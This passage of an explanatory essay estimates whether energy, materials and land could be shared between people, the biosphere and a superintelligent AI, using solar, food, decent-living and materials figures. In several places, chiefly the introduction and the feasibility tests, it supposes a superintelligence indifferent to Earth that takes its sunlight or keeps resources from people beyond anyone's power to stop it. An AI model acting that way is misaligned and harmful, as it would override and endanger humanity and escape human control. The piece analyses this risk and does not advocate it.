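# Can energy and materials be divided between humans, the biosphere and AI?

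## What is to be divided, and what feasible means

People, advanced AI systems and the biosphere (all living things on Earth, with the cycles of water, carbon and nutrients that sustain them) all depend on energy, materials and, on Earth, land. Whether all three could have what they need, at once and for a long time, depends partly on physics and partly on who would be in control. Most of the argument concerns a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human or human organisation at nearly every task. Such an AI could presumably build on a scale that people cannot, and its demand for energy might grow to match.

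Some writers expect AIs to move into space. Ugo Bardi, a chemist who writes about resource depletion, bases his argument in *The Limits to AIs* on the ecological rule that two species cannot live indefinitely on the same limiting resource. He concludes that AIs would avoid this conflict by moving to orbit, where sunlight is stronger and constant, and would mostly leave Earth's surface alone. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber made a similar prediction in a speech that TelecomTV's *Moonshot* reports. He said AIs will notice that most resources are in space and very few are in the thin film of the biosphere.

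Others accept the astronomy but reject the conclusion. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that an AI with no interest in life on Earth would not give up even the small fraction of sunlight that Earth needs, because doing so would still leave it with slightly less energy. He uses the same figures for the size of the solar system as his opponents do, so the figures cannot settle the disagreement, though it is hard to judge either side without them.

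### Power, energy, stocks and flows

Energy is the capacity to cause change, measured in joules. Power is the rate at which something uses or delivers energy, measured in watts, where one watt is one joule per second. *The Physics of Sustainability* (Halloy, Chatzimpiros and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with ten million joules, roughly the energy in 250 grams of petrol. That would run a human body, at about 100 watts, for about a day. A kitchen appliance at 1,000 watts would use it in under three hours, and a car at 100 kilowatts in 100 seconds. For whole civilisations, convenient units are the terawatt (TW), a trillion watts, and the exajoule (EJ), 10^18 joules.

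A resource can be a stock or a flow. Halloy and colleagues define a stock as a finite reserve that users can exhaust, and a flow (they write "flux") as something that keeps arriving at a limited rate. Sunlight is a flow. Nobody can use tomorrow's sunlight today, and any that nobody captures goes off into space. Strictly speaking, the Sun is a stock of hydrogen, but it has about five billion years left and no one controls how fast it burns. Dividing a flow therefore means dividing a rate, and one party's use this year takes nothing from anyone else next year.

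Metals are stocks, and so is deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen in seawater that could fuel fusion reactors. Fusion destroys deuterium, but the copper in a discarded chip can be recovered. This takes energy because use scatters metals and mixes them together. Extracting new copper also takes energy. Halloy and colleagues point out that producing one kilogram from ore with 1 per cent copper means mining and crushing 100 kilograms of rock. With enough power for recycling, a fixed stock of metal can be used many times.

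The line between stocks and flows is not always sharp. Groundwater behaves as a flow where rain refills an aquifer faster than people pump it, and as a stock where they pump faster. Land is also hard to classify. Its area is fixed and nobody uses it up, but much of its value for plants and solar panels comes from the flow of light that falls on it. Plants and panels compete for that light, so a field under close-packed panels grows very little.

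Earth exchanges almost no matter with space, but a great deal of energy. Halloy and colleagues estimate that meteorites bring in about one kilogram per second, compared with roughly 10^21 kilograms of air, water and soil in the thin shell where life exists. In practice, life has to keep reusing the atoms already here. Energy arrives from the Sun at about 10^17 watts and leaves as infrared radiation at nearly the same rate. Heat from Earth's interior adds only about 10^13 watts and the tides about 10^12, so sunlight supplies nearly all of the natural flow.

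### The supply

Two measurements and some school geometry give the size of that flow. The International Astronomical Union (IAU) publishes standard values for the Sun and planets so that astronomers all convert units in the same way. The IAU's *Resolution B3 on recommended nominal conversion constants* (2015) gives 1,361 watts for each square metre that faces the Sun at Earth's distance, above the atmosphere. Call this S, and call the distance d, which is 1.496 × 10^11 metres. The Sun shines about equally in all directions, so its total output is S times the area of a sphere of radius d:

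solar output = 4π d² × S = 2.81 × 10^23 m² × 1,361 W/m² ≈ 3.83 × 10^26 W

Earth stands in this light as a disc. With a radius R of 6.371 × 10^6 metres, the figure in NASA's *Compare Earth and the Moon*, it catches:

intercepted sunlight = π R² × S = 1.275 × 10^14 m² × 1,361 W/m² ≈ 1.74 × 10^17 W

Dividing one by the other, S cancels out and only the geometry remains:

Earth's share = π R² / 4π d² ≈ 4.5 × 10^-10

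That is one part in 2.2 billion. Yudkowsky reaches the same ratio, as do Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*.

Clouds, ice and bright ground reflect about 30 per cent of the intercepted sunlight back to space, which leaves about 1.2 × 10^17 watts to warm the planet, drive the weather and feed plants. Earth's surface has four times the area of the disc that intercepts the sunlight, so the average over day and night, poles and equator, is about 340 watts per square metre at the top of the atmosphere, before any reflection.

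Human energy use is small by comparison. According to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026), the world's total energy supply passed 600 EJ in 2025, up 1.7 per cent on the year before. That is an average of about 19 TW. Nachtrieb and Smith use 633 EJ, or 20 TW, and 20 TW is accurate enough for this budget. Intercepted sunlight is nearly 9,000 times as large, and solar output about 19 trillion times. Yet fossil fuels, a shrinking stock, still make up 86 per cent of the supply, by the Energy Institute's count.

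A common yardstick for such quantities is the Kardashev scale, which the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964. On the usual reading, a Type I civilisation can use the energy available on its planet, Type II the full output of its star, and Type III that of its galaxy. In January 2026 the rocket company SpaceX applied to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American regulator of satellite radio, for permission to launch up to a million satellites as orbital data centres. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) quotes the company's description of the system as a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization". Even on the generous assumption that each satellite used a megawatt, the million together would use 1 TW, or one part in 380 trillion of the Sun's output.

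Matter in the solar system is also plentiful, but far less lopsidedly so. The masses of Earth and the Moon below come from NASA, and Mercury's from the Las Cumbres Observatory. Jupiter's follows from the IAU constants. *Masses of the Main Asteroid Belt and the Kuiper Belt* (Pitjeva and Pitjev, 2018) provides the figures for the asteroid belt (the ring of rocky bodies between Mars and Jupiter) and the Kuiper belt (the ring of icy bodies beyond Neptune). It estimates both masses from the belts' gravitational pull on the planets, using more than 800,000 observations of planets and spacecraft.

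| Body | Mass (kg) | Mass relative to Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Main asteroid belt | 2.4 × 10^21 | 0.0004 |
| Moon | 7.3 × 10^22 | 0.012 |
| Kuiper belt | 1.2 × 10^23 | 0.020 |
| Mercury | 3.3 × 10^23 | 0.055 |
| Earth | 6.0 × 10^24 | 1 |
| Jupiter | 1.9 × 10^27 | 318 |

The asteroid belt has only about a thirtieth of the Moon's mass, but that is still some two million times the mass of everything people have built, which Halloy and colleagues put at around 10^15 kilograms. The 301 largest asteroids hold at least nine-tenths of the belt's mass. Jupiter is the most massive planet, but it consists almost entirely of hydrogen and helium, so it is a poor source of metals. Earth's own mass is hard to count as available, because nearly all of it lies deeper than any mine, and humans and the biosphere live on the surface.

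All these figures are upper bounds. Halloy and colleagues distinguish a resource's hard limit, which physics sets, from its soft limit, the point at which getting more becomes impractical or not worth the damage. The hard limit is the total amount of a stock, or the maximum rate at which a flow arrives. The soft limit can be many orders of magnitude lower. It is unknown for asteroid metals, and they call asteroid mining speculative and unproven.

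### Three tests of feasibility

"Is there enough for everyone?" combines several questions, and people often get confused by answering one and assuming the others are settled. A division of resources is feasible only if it passes separate tests of supply and compatibility and can also be upheld.

To test whether supply is sufficient, add up what people, the biosphere and AI need of each resource and compare the sum with what exists. Each resource needs its own test, because a surplus of iron does not make up for a shortage of phosphorus. Demand and shares must be stated as amounts rather than growth rates, because no finite supply is enough for a party whose demand never levels off. This is true even of the deuterium in the oceans. Nachtrieb and Smith multiply the 33 grams in each cubic metre of seawater by the volume of the oceans, and get 2.27 × 10^19 moles. Complete fusion would release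 694 billion joules per mole, so the stock comes to 1.58 × 10^31 joules, or 15.8 trillion EJ. At today's rate of use, that would last 25 billion years, longer than the Sun. If demand grew by 3 per cent a year, however, by their formula the deuterium would be gone in about 680 years, and demand would exceed the Sun's entire output in roughly 1,000. These figures are not a forecast, since something would surely slow the growth first.

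Compatibility concerns whether the side effects of one use ruin another. Two uses can fit easily within the total and still be incompatible because one shades, heats, poisons or crowds out the other. Compatibility therefore depends heavily on where and how each party uses its share, while the supply test covers only totals.

Upholding the division means preventing anyone with the power to break it from doing so. This requires a party, or a balance among several, that is both able and willing to keep the shares in place for as long as they are supposed to last. That party might be a government, a group of states under a treaty, or an AI. Some parties might be willing but unable, or able but unwilling. For example, governments might sincerely agree to protect Earth's sunlight but have no means of stopping a builder in orbit around the Sun, while an AI might have the means but be unwilling to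 use them.

Suppose AI on Earth ran on fusion, fuelled by deuterium from seawater, at 1.2 × 10^17 watts, equal to all the sunlight that Earth absorbs. The deuterium would last about four million years, so this plan easily passes on supply. It fails on compatibility because all of that power becomes waste heat. Earth would have to shed twice as much heat as it does now, which it could do only at temperatures that people could not survive.

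The same machines could instead run off the planet on a Dyson swarm, a very large number of separate solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Their waste heat would go into space instead of into the oceans. To keep a gap open so that Earth still gets its sunlight, the swarm's owner would give up one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. Supply is ample, and the shares can exist side by side if the engineering works. But even with the same physics, the plan fails on upholding if the owner cares nothing for Earth and nobody else can make it keep the gap open.

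With a wide margin on supply, granting Earth its share means giving up little. Bardi and Yudkowsky disagree about whether that alone gives anyone a reason to grant it, and that question is easier to judge once the sizes of the shares are known.

The budget therefore begins with needs. People come first and the biosphere second, because they have minimum requirements, set by biology and decent living conditions, and researchers have measured many of these. AI comes third because its demand has no obvious upper limit. The physical limits come next: how much of AI's demand Earth can support, what energy and materials lie beyond Earth, and whether Earth could stay habitable beside a large solar collector. It makes sense to ask who would do the dividing only after that. That part covers how resources would be divided if prices alone decided, what a powerful AI would give up by sparing Earth, the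 rules people have proposed, and what might make a division last.

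## How much energy, material and land people need

The least a person could live on is the power of a living body, about 100 watts. Averaged over adults and children, people need roughly 2,100 kilocalories of food a day. At 4,184 joules per kilocalorie, that comes to

2,100 × 4,184 J ÷ 86,400 s ≈ 102 W

People also need homes, hospitals, schools and transport, and most people who have them want much more. The table gives four levels of energy use for a population of ten billion, which the world may reach later this century. The last column compares each total with the 1.74 × 10^17 watts of sunlight that Earth intercepts.

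| Level | Watts per person | Total for ten billion (TW) | Share of intercepted sunlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily metabolism | 100 | 1 | 1 part in 170,000 |
| Decent living energy | 485 | 4.9 | 1 part in 36,000 |
| Today's world average | 2,400 | 24 | 1 part in 7,000 |
| Today's rich countries | 10,000 | 100 | 1 part in 1,700 |

Today's average is 20 TW divided among about 8.2 billion people. The rich-country figure of 10 kilowatts per person is a rougher estimate, but it seems fair for a rich life as people now live it. In *The labour and resource use requirements of a good life for all*, McElroy and O'Neill (2024) count the energy behind everything a country consumes, including imports. Their 2012 figure for the UK is 255 gigajoules (GJ) per person a year, or 8.1 kilowatts. The US figure is 91 per cent higher, or about 15 kilowatts. National statistics, which leave out the energy behind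 imports, give a US figure closer to 9 or 10 kilowatts.

### Decent living energy

Decent living energy is the energy needed to give a person adequate food, housing, health care, schooling and transport. Most estimates start from a list that Narasimha Rao and Jihoon Min published in 2018. The list includes enough food, a fridge, living space at a comfortable temperature, clean water, clinics, schools, a phone and motorised travel. Each item had to serve a basic need without stopping other people from meeting theirs. It also had to be either the only way of meeting that need or the way most people in the world prefer.

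*Providing decent living with minimum energy* (Millward-Hopkins, Steinberger and colleagues, 2020) calculates the energy needed to provide everything on the list. It multiplies the amount of each item a person needs by the energy required per unit, then adds up the results. For example, it allows each person 15 square metres of floor space. Heating and cooling a very well-insulated building takes 20 to 60 megajoules per square metre a year, so at 40 megajoules per square metre, a person needs 0.6 gigajoules a year, or 19 watts. Construction adds about the same amount when its energy use is spread over the building's life.

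The energy a person needs totals 15.3 GJ a year, or 485 watts, and ranges from 13 to 18.4 GJ across 119 countries, depending mainly on climate and travel distances. Food supply and transport are the largest identifiable items, at about 3 GJ each. Shelter, health care and hygiene take about 1.5 GJ each. Clothing, schools and communications together take nearly 2 GJ, and shops, freight and the power system itself use the remaining 3 GJ or so.

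This figure assumes the best available technology everywhere, four people to a household and very little flying. Under the looser assumptions that Millward-Hopkins and colleagues also tried, it rises to 24 GJ with somewhat higher consumption, 26 GJ with less advanced technology, and 40 GJ, or about 1,270 watts, with both. They regard even 40 GJ as ambitious.

Kikstra, Mastrucci and colleagues (2021), in *Decent living gaps and energy needs around the world*, assumed today's technology and still arrived at only 17 GJ per person per year, or 540 watts. This agrees with the earlier study partly by luck, because a shorter list of needs roughly offsets the less efficient machines. Kikstra and colleagues allow about 8,500 kilometres of travel a year, less on average than the earlier study, and count a television and a phone where Millward-Hopkins and colleagues count laptops and data networks.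 They also estimate that building the missing homes, roads, railways and water systems by 2040 would take a one-off 290 exajoules or so, less than nine months of the world's current final energy use.

Other estimates vary more. *Providing decent living standards for all is possible* (Vélez, 2025) gives a range of 9 to 36 GJ per person per year for earlier research, or 285 to 1,140 watts. *Future Energy and Material Scenarios Based on Decent Living Standards* (Vélez-Henao, Streeck and colleagues, 2026), a review of 96 studies, attributes much of the uncertainty to transport.

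The figures for decent living are for final energy, the electricity and fuel that reach users. The 20 TW of current use is primary energy, which also includes losses in power stations and refineries. Current final energy use is about 400 exajoules a year, or 1.6 kilowatts per person, and decent living needs a bit under a third of that. Much of today's energy is wasted even after delivery. According to the Energy Institute's review, two-thirds of world supply is lost as heat.

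McElroy and O'Neill get a far higher estimate because they change what people buy but not how the economy produces it. They take British household and government spending, cut it down to Rao and Min's list, and trace the remaining purchases back through existing supply chains. This gives 89 GJ a year, or 2.8 kilowatts. Meeting a more generous standard, based on group discussions about what British people consider an acceptable minimum, takes 165 GJ a year, or 5.2 kilowatts.

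Their accounting seems to give high figures. By their estimate, the average person in the world already uses more than 89 GJ, whereas Millward-Hopkins and colleagues put the world average at 80 GJ even in primary energy. But the gap between 15 and 89 GJ is too wide for accounting alone to explain. Most of it probably reflects real differences between an economy rebuilt for efficiency and today's economy. For ten billion people, 5 TW is therefore best treated as an engineering target. A figure between 10 and 30 TW looks more likely if technology and habits improve only moderately.

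### Why 800 gigawatts would not keep people alive

A much smaller number often comes up in arguments about AI. *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, multiplies 100 watts by eight billion people to get 800 gigawatts, and asks whether a superintelligence would spare even that much. The arithmetic is correct, but 800 gigawatts counts only the energy in the food people eat. Producing that food takes much more, because most of the energy is lost when sunlight or electricity is turned into food.

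Halloy and colleagues estimate that living things absorb about 10^16 watts of sunlight and store about 1 per cent of it, or 10^14 watts, as plant matter. Kleidon (2022) explains in *How to sustain the terrestrial biosphere in the Anthropocene?* that part of the loss comes from the chemistry of photosynthesis. A plant needs at least eight photons of red light to fix one atom of carbon, or 1,387 kilojoules per mole of carbon. The resulting sugar holds only about 480 kilojoules per mole of carbon (40 kilojoules per gram).

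480 ÷ 1,387 ≈ 35 per cent

That is the best a leaf could do with red light it has already absorbed. Leaves do worse in sunlight, because about half of it is at wavelengths plants cannot use. Leaves also have to draw carbon dioxide from air that contains little of it, and plants burn much of their sugar to stay alive.

Farming loses still more. Fields lie bare for part of the year, and people eat the grain but not the straw. World cereal yields average about 4 tonnes per hectare a year, and grain holds about 14 megajoules per kilogram, so an average hectare produces food at about 1,800 watts, or 0.18 watts per square metre. Feeding one person takes

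100 W ÷ 0.18 W/m² ≈ 560 m²

The ground receives about 190 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over day, night and seasons, so those 560 square metres collect about 105 kilowatts. Eight billion people would need roughly 800 terawatts, a thousand times the figure on the website. Ten billion would need just over 1,000 terawatts, or about 0.6 per cent of the sunlight Earth intercepts.

This is also why the 485 watts for decent living are easy to misread. Millward-Hopkins and colleagues count the energy used to grow, move and cook food, but not the energy in the food itself. That is reasonable in a study of fuel and electricity, but it means they assume a living planet where crops can grow in open fields under sunlight.

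### Farmland

In practice people use far more than 560 square metres each. According to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, crops cover about 16 million square kilometres and pasture about 32 million, together roughly a third of all land. That is close to 2,000 square metres of cropland and 4,000 of pasture per person. Most of the difference comes from raising animals, which turn only a small part of their feed into meat and milk. Waste, cotton, biofuels and poor soils add to it. At today's area per person, ten billion people would need 58 million square kilometres, or two-fifths of all land.

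A decent diet could take much less land. *Water, land, materials, and emissions for providing decent living standards* (Vélez-Henao, Streeck and colleagues, 2026) estimates the land needed to provide everything on the decent-living list in 176 countries. In its efficient case, where people eat half as much meat, cycle more and use low-carbon electricity, the land needed ranges from about 1,400 to 6,600 square metres per person. The 7.3 billion people alive in 2015 would need 20 million square kilometres in total. At the same average, ten billion people would need about 27 million, a little over half of today's farmland.

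People put the most pressure on other species through their use of land. Ten billion people living like Americans would use fuel and electricity equal to 1/1,700 of the sunlight Earth intercepts, but people already occupy a third of the land, and that third is better for growing plants than the rest. Ecologists measure this pressure by how much potential plant growth people harvest or prevent, which they call human appropriation of net primary production (HANPP).

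### Food from electricity

Crops can be grown indoors under lamps instead of in fields. Good LEDs turn about 70 per cent of their electricity into light. Suppose the leaves catch 90 per cent of that light and store 35 per cent of it as sugar, the plant keeps 60 per cent of the sugar after respiration, and half of what it builds is edible. Then about 7 per cent of the electricity ends up as energy in food. Real crops do worse, because seedlings leave much of the floor bare and strong light saturates the leaves. At a more realistic 3 per cent, feeding one person takes 3.3 kilowatts of electricity, more than the average person now uses for everything.

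Microbes are much better at turning electricity into food. An electrolyser splits water into hydrogen and oxygen, and certain bacteria live on the hydrogen, building their cells from carbon dioxide and ammonia. The Finnish company Solar Foods already makes a protein powder this way. If electrolysis is 70 per cent efficient and the bacteria store 40 per cent of the hydrogen's energy, 28 per cent of the electricity ends up in the cells. Stirring, drying and supplying the gases might bring that down to 20 per cent, in which case feeding one person would take 500 watts of electricity.

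The table compares the three routes. For the electric routes, the area is that of 20 per cent efficient solar panels packed edge to edge in average sunlight.

| Route | Power to feed one person | Total for ten billion (TW) | Area per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grain in open fields | 105 kW of sunlight | 1,050 | 560 m² |
| Crops under lamps | 3.3 kW of electricity | 33 | 87 m² |
| Microbes fed on hydrogen | 0.5 kW of electricity | 5 | 13 m² |

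Panels for the microbial route would cover about 130,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Greece. Kleidon thinks technology of this general kind could resolve the conflict between people and nature. Photovoltaic panels capture solar energy far more efficiently than leaves, and desalination can supply water where there is too little rain, so people could in principle take less from natural plant growth even as their energy use rises.

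The figures for the electric routes are rough, and they make microbial food look better than it is. Bacterial powder is mostly protein, and nobody could live on it alone. A full diet would also need minerals, as well as starch and fat from crops or further chemistry. Producing it would require a working industry of electrolysers, tanks and panels, much more than a field needs. Still, the figures show roughly how much energy it would take to do without farmland. Decent living plus microbial food would take about 1 kilowatt per person, or 10 TW for ten billion people. With lamp-grown food it would take 3.8 kilowatts per person, or 38 TW, nearly twice what humanity uses today.

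### Life support without a biosphere

Besides providing food, the biosphere renews the air, cleans the water and breaks down waste, and several groups have tried to do all of this in a sealed building. The most famous attempt was Biosphere 2, a 1.3-hectare glasshouse in Arizona where eight people lived from September 1991 to September 1993. They grew about four-fifths of their food on roughly 2,000 square metres, or 250 per person. Farming took much of their time, and they lost a lot of weight.

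The air was a bigger problem. Over 16 months oxygen fell from 21 per cent to about 14, and the managers had to pump more in. Microbes in the rich soil were using up oxygen faster than the plants could replace it. Normally the carbon dioxide the microbes gave off would have revealed this, but the bare concrete absorbed much of it. Most of the vertebrate species and all the pollinating insects died out. The building relied throughout on an outside power plant for pumping and cooling.

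Smaller and simpler systems have kept their air in better balance. In the 1970s, crews of up to three spent as long as six months in BIOS-3, a sealed steel habitat in Siberia. They recycled nearly all their air and most of their water, but brought in some of their food, including meat. The facility drew about 400 kilowatts, or more than 130 kilowatts per person. LED lighting would cut that severalfold. In 2017 and 2018, rotating crews of four spent 370 days in a Chinese habitat called Yuegong-1, whose operators reported recycling 98 per cent of its materials.

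Much of the difficulty of sustaining closed habitats comes from their small size. Earth's atmosphere holds so much oxygen that photosynthesis could stop for centuries before anyone had trouble breathing. A sealed building holds enough for months, so a small imbalance soon becomes an emergency. Bigger stores and better controls would help, and nothing in these results suggests that closed life support is physically impossible. But all these habitats got their power, spare parts and usually some of their food from outside. Nobody has yet kept even a village alive for a generation without a biosphere, so for now the human share of energy and materials has to include what a biosphere needs.

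### Materials

People's material needs can be measured as a stock and a yearly flow. The stock is the mass of the buildings, roads, vehicles and machines they use. The flow is the raw material needed each year to supply food and energy and to maintain the stock. Vélez-Henao and colleagues calculate the part of the flow that goes to replacement by dividing the stock by its lifetime. If a person's share of buildings and equipment weighs 38 tonnes and lasts 50 years on average, replacing it takes about 0.8 tonnes a year.

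Streeck, Veléz-Henao and colleagues (2025), in *Small increases in material stocks to achieve decent living standards globally*, calculate that decent living requires a world average of 38 tonnes of material stock per person. The figure ranges from 26 tonnes in Bangladesh to 63 in Estonia, depending on household size, diet and how much material goes into construction. For ten billion people, the average comes to 3.8 × 10^14 kilograms, well under half the mass of everything humans have made so far. They find that providing what people now lack would add only about 12 per cent to the world's existing stock. At recent building rates, that could happen by 2030 if all new construction went to those people. If construction stays as unequal as it is now, the additional stock needed could be ten times greater.

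Johan Vélez-Henao and Stefan Pauliuk at the University of Freiburg made the first estimate of the yearly flow. *Raw material requirements for reducing global poverty calculated by weight* (2023), a summary of their work, gives about six tonnes per person a year. With 2015 technology, the newer estimate for 176 countries ranges from 3 tonnes in Ethiopia to 16 in South Africa. Much of this is fuel. South Africa burns coal for most of its electricity, and low-carbon power alone would cut its figure by three-quarters. In the efficient case, the national averages fall to between 2 and 5 tonnes. The total for 7.3 billion people is then 24 billion tonnes a year, about a quarter of what the world extracted and harvested in 2015. Ten billion people would need about 33 billion tonnes. Both totals are well below what the world already uses, but they don't show whether a particular metal would run short.

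### A floor, and the trouble with freezing it

A floor is a minimum that everyone gets, however the rest is used. The argument for setting one is that basic needs can be satisfied. A person needs a certain amount of food and warmth, and ten times as much does no more good. In the country-level research that Millward-Hopkins and colleagues review, measures such as life expectancy improve with energy use at first but level off above 100 to 150 GJ of primary energy per person a year, or 3 to 5 kilowatts. A floor also sets a definite number for any division of resources to meet, and 5 TW, or even 30, is modest.

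An adequate total does not guarantee everyone a decent standard of living, though. About 100 of the 119 countries in the 2020 study already use more energy per person than decent living requires, and many of them still have widespread poverty. Vélez-Henao and colleagues calculate that if South Africa, one of the world's most unequal countries, kept its current inequality, bringing its poorest tenth up to a decent standard would mean a national footprint seven times the minimum needed for everyone to live decently. If the same multiplier held for energy everywhere, 5 TW would become 34 TW.

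The first argument against fixing this minimum permanently is that it provides so little. McElroy and O'Neill point out that Rao and Min's list has no beds, chairs or cutlery. Most families would live in a space the size of a one-bedroom flat, and schooling would stop after nine years. Health spending would be 18 per cent of the British level, and there would be no money for police, courts, universities or care of the elderly. Rao and Min say that their standards are necessary but not sufficient for well-being. An AI that gave people only this and kept everything else would be holding them in poverty by most readers' standards.

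Lists of needs also go out of date. In 1850 the average person used a little over 20 GJ of primary energy a year, or about 630 watts. That is more than decent living would require today with the best technology, but people then had no refrigeration, electric light or telephones, and no vaccines against most diseases. A minimum set in watts would have missed nearly everything that later made life better. A minimum set in services, such as square metres of warm housing and numbers of hospital beds, is safer because better technology can reduce the energy needed to provide them. But a list of services written in 1850 would still have left out the telephone, and Millward-Hopkins and colleagues admit that their list also reflects the time in which it was written.

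So there is a good case for letting the floor rise as people learn what is possible, and past growth gives some idea of how much energy that would take. World energy use has grown 35-fold in two centuries while population grew eightfold (Peters 2025, *From fossil fuels to photovoltaics*), so use per person has risen about 4.4 times. The same growth over the next two centuries would raise the world average from 2.4 kilowatts per person to about 10.5, roughly what rich countries use now. Ten billion people would then need 105 TW, five times today's total, and a floor fixed at 485 watts would guarantee each of them less than a twentieth of the average.

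## How much the biosphere needs

The rest of life, like people, needs more energy than its food contains. Plants and other photosynthesisers feed almost every other organism. Kleidon estimates that those on land store about 112 TW after their own respiration, which is their net primary production (NPP). Algae in the sea add roughly 60 TW. The total is about 170 TW, less than twice what ten billion people would use at rich-country rates. Nearly everything would die if the whole biosphere were limited to that amount. It would be the same mistake as allowing people only the 800 gigawatts in their food.

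### From sunlight to plant growth

Halloy and colleagues give the energy flows as powers of ten. Of the 10^17 W of sunlight that reaches Earth, about 10^16 W evaporates water, 10^15 W drives winds and ocean currents, and photosynthesis stores 10^14 W. A closer figure for evaporation is 4 × 10^16 W, a third of the sunlight that Earth absorbs. Plant growth also depends on the larger flows, so they are not spare energy for other uses.

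Kleidon's account of how leaves work explains why. A leaf takes in carbon dioxide through small pores, and water vapour escapes through the same pores. On average a plant gains about 2 grams of carbon for each kilogram of water it loses. Evaporating that kilogram takes about 2,500 kilojoules, while 2 grams of carbon in the form of sugar hold 78 kilojoules:

2,500 kJ ÷ 78 kJ ≈ 32

For every joule a plant stores as sugar, about 32 joules go into evaporating water. The plant then burns half its sugar to stay alive, so each joule of growth requires about 64 joules of evaporation. Kleidon's totals for all land give about the same ratio, with evaporation taking about 7,000 TW and growth storing 112 TW. The land surface absorbs about 20,700 TW, about three times as much as evaporation takes. Much of the remainder warms the ground and the air above it. The warm air rises and carries vapour away,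 and the air that sinks to replace it brings fresh carbon dioxide to the leaves.

Land plants also depend on water evaporated from the sea. Winds carry a net 46,000 cubic kilometres of it to land each year, and evaporating that much takes another 3,650 TW of sunlight. Plants turn only about half a per cent of the light that the land absorbs into growth, but the other 99.5 per cent keeps them warm and supplied with water and air.

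### How much light life could spare

Temperature sets the tightest limit. Earth absorbs about 240 watts per square metre on average, so losing 1 per cent of its sunlight would remove 2.4. Climate scientists' central estimates imply that each watt per square metre changes the global temperature by about 0.8 °C once oceans and ice have adjusted:

2.4 W/m² × 0.8 °C per W/m² ≈ 1.9 °C

A lasting cut of 3 per cent would therefore cool the planet by nearly 6 °C, about as much as it cooled in the last ice age. Life as a whole survived the ice ages, though with far less forest, and farming began only after the last one ended. If the aim is to keep roughly today's biosphere, 99 per cent is a fair reading of "nearly all" the sunlight. The remaining 1 per cent is 1,700 TW, about 85 times the power humanity uses.

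Greenhouse gases can partly make up for lost sunlight. When the young Sun was nearly a third dimmer, Earth still had liquid oceans, probably because its air trapped more heat, but the biosphere then consisted of microbes. Extra carbon dioxide also acidifies the sea, and a planet that gets less sunlight at the same temperature has less evaporation and less rain.

The biosphere also needs light at the right wavelengths. According to Kleidon, about 55 per cent of the energy in sunlight is at wavelengths that photosynthesis can use. A filter that passed only those wavelengths would give plants all the light they can use, but it would also remove nearly half the planet's heating, and the oceans would freeze. Infrared from warm machinery in space could supply the missing heat, but plants could not photosynthesise with infrared alone. Too much heat, including waste heat from industry, is also harmful,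 because the leaves of most plants fail somewhere between 40 and 50 °C.

The biosphere's share is therefore about 1.7 × 10^17 W, essentially all the sunlight Earth intercepts. People can still use some of this energy, because uses of sunlight on Earth can overlap. A solar panel in a desert turns a fifth of the light into electricity, which becomes heat on Earth when it is used. The panel takes light only from whatever would have grown underneath it. People and other species on Earth compete mostly for land and plant growth.

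### Kleidon's way out

Kleidon describes this competition in terms of free energy, which is energy that can do work. Sunlight carries plenty of free energy because the Sun's surface is at about 5,500 °C. The infrared that Earth sends back to space has an effective temperature of about −18 °C and carries very little. In between, there are three main ways to extract free energy. The atmosphere works as a heat engine and turns under 1 per cent of sunlight into wind. Photosynthesis converts up to about 3 per cent in humid regions and nothing in a desert without water. Solar panels convert about 20 per cent.

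For most of history, photosynthesis fed both people and wild ecosystems. Water and the exchange of gases limit how much it can produce, so what people took was no longer available to other species. Kleidon attributes deforestation and much of the loss of biodiversity to this competition. Cropland and grazing land account for 31 of the 112 TW of plant growth on land, though wild grazers, insects and soil organisms still eat part of that.

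The total is not quite fixed. Deep roots let plants store wet-season water for the dry season, which Kleidon estimates adds about 12 TW to growth on land. People could do something similar on a larger scale. Spreading all the runoff back over the land would add 36 TW, or 32 per cent, but it would leave no rivers.

Desalination looks better because pushing seawater through a membrane takes about 4 kilojoules per litre, against 2,500 for evaporating it. At that rate, 6 TW could desalinate 46,000 cubic kilometres a year, as much water as winds bring ashore. Solar panels supplying that power would cover 177,000 square kilometres. Another 550,000 square kilometres would provide 18 TW, about the world's energy use when Kleidon wrote. The two areas together are half a per cent of all land, and much of that could be desert.

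Kleidon calls these rough estimates that ignore practical difficulties. One large difficulty is moving fresh water from the coast into the Sahara. Lifting a litre by 500 metres takes 4.9 kilojoules, more than desalinating it, so irrigating a high interior would more than double the energy needed, and the pipes would be an additional cost. Watering deserts would also change rainfall elsewhere and displace the species that live there. Cheap energy makes it possible to leave more for nature but doesn't ensure it, since people could equally well use it to clear forest faster.

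### The case against high-power industry

Halloy and colleagues start from much the same physics but reach nearly the opposite conclusion, because they look at matter as well as energy. They call a system sustainable if it can keep going for millennia without making Earth less habitable. Life has done this on about 1 watt per kilogram of organism. It is built mostly from six elements (carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen, oxygen, phosphorus and sulphur), which it recycles at ordinary temperatures. A combustion engine runs at about 1,000 watts per kilogram. Industry uses up to 80 elements, purifies them, mixes them in alloys and devices, then scatters them. It extracts about a million kilograms a second and recycles roughly a tenth of that.

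They think efficiency cannot make such a system last, because every round of use disperses some material and the second law of thermodynamics rules out perfect recycling. They include renewable energy equipment in what they call "zombie technologies", which keep spreading although they cannot last. They propose using much less power and material, and replacing most purified metals with chemistry closer to that of living things.

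Industry does not need perfect recycling, though. If each round recovers a fraction r of a metal, a kilogram gets 1/(1 − r) uses on average. At 24 per cent, the European Union's figure for metals, that is 1.3 uses. At 90 per cent it is 10. At 99 per cent it is 100, which would keep the metal in use for 5,000 years if each product lasted 50. Lead from car batteries comes close to 99 per cent in some rich countries, but hardly any other metal does.

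Dilution is the more serious problem. The theoretical minimum work needed to separate copper from a mixture rises only slowly as the copper thins out, from about 0.2 megajoules per kilogram of copper at a concentration of 1 per cent to 0.5 at one part per million. But extracting copper in practice also means digging up and crushing the rock that contains it. Crushing takes about 50 kilojoules per kilogram of rock, or 5 megajoules per kilogram of copper at 1 per cent and 50,000 at one part per million. Metal scattered that thinly is lost for most purposes, even to a civilisation with a lot of energy.

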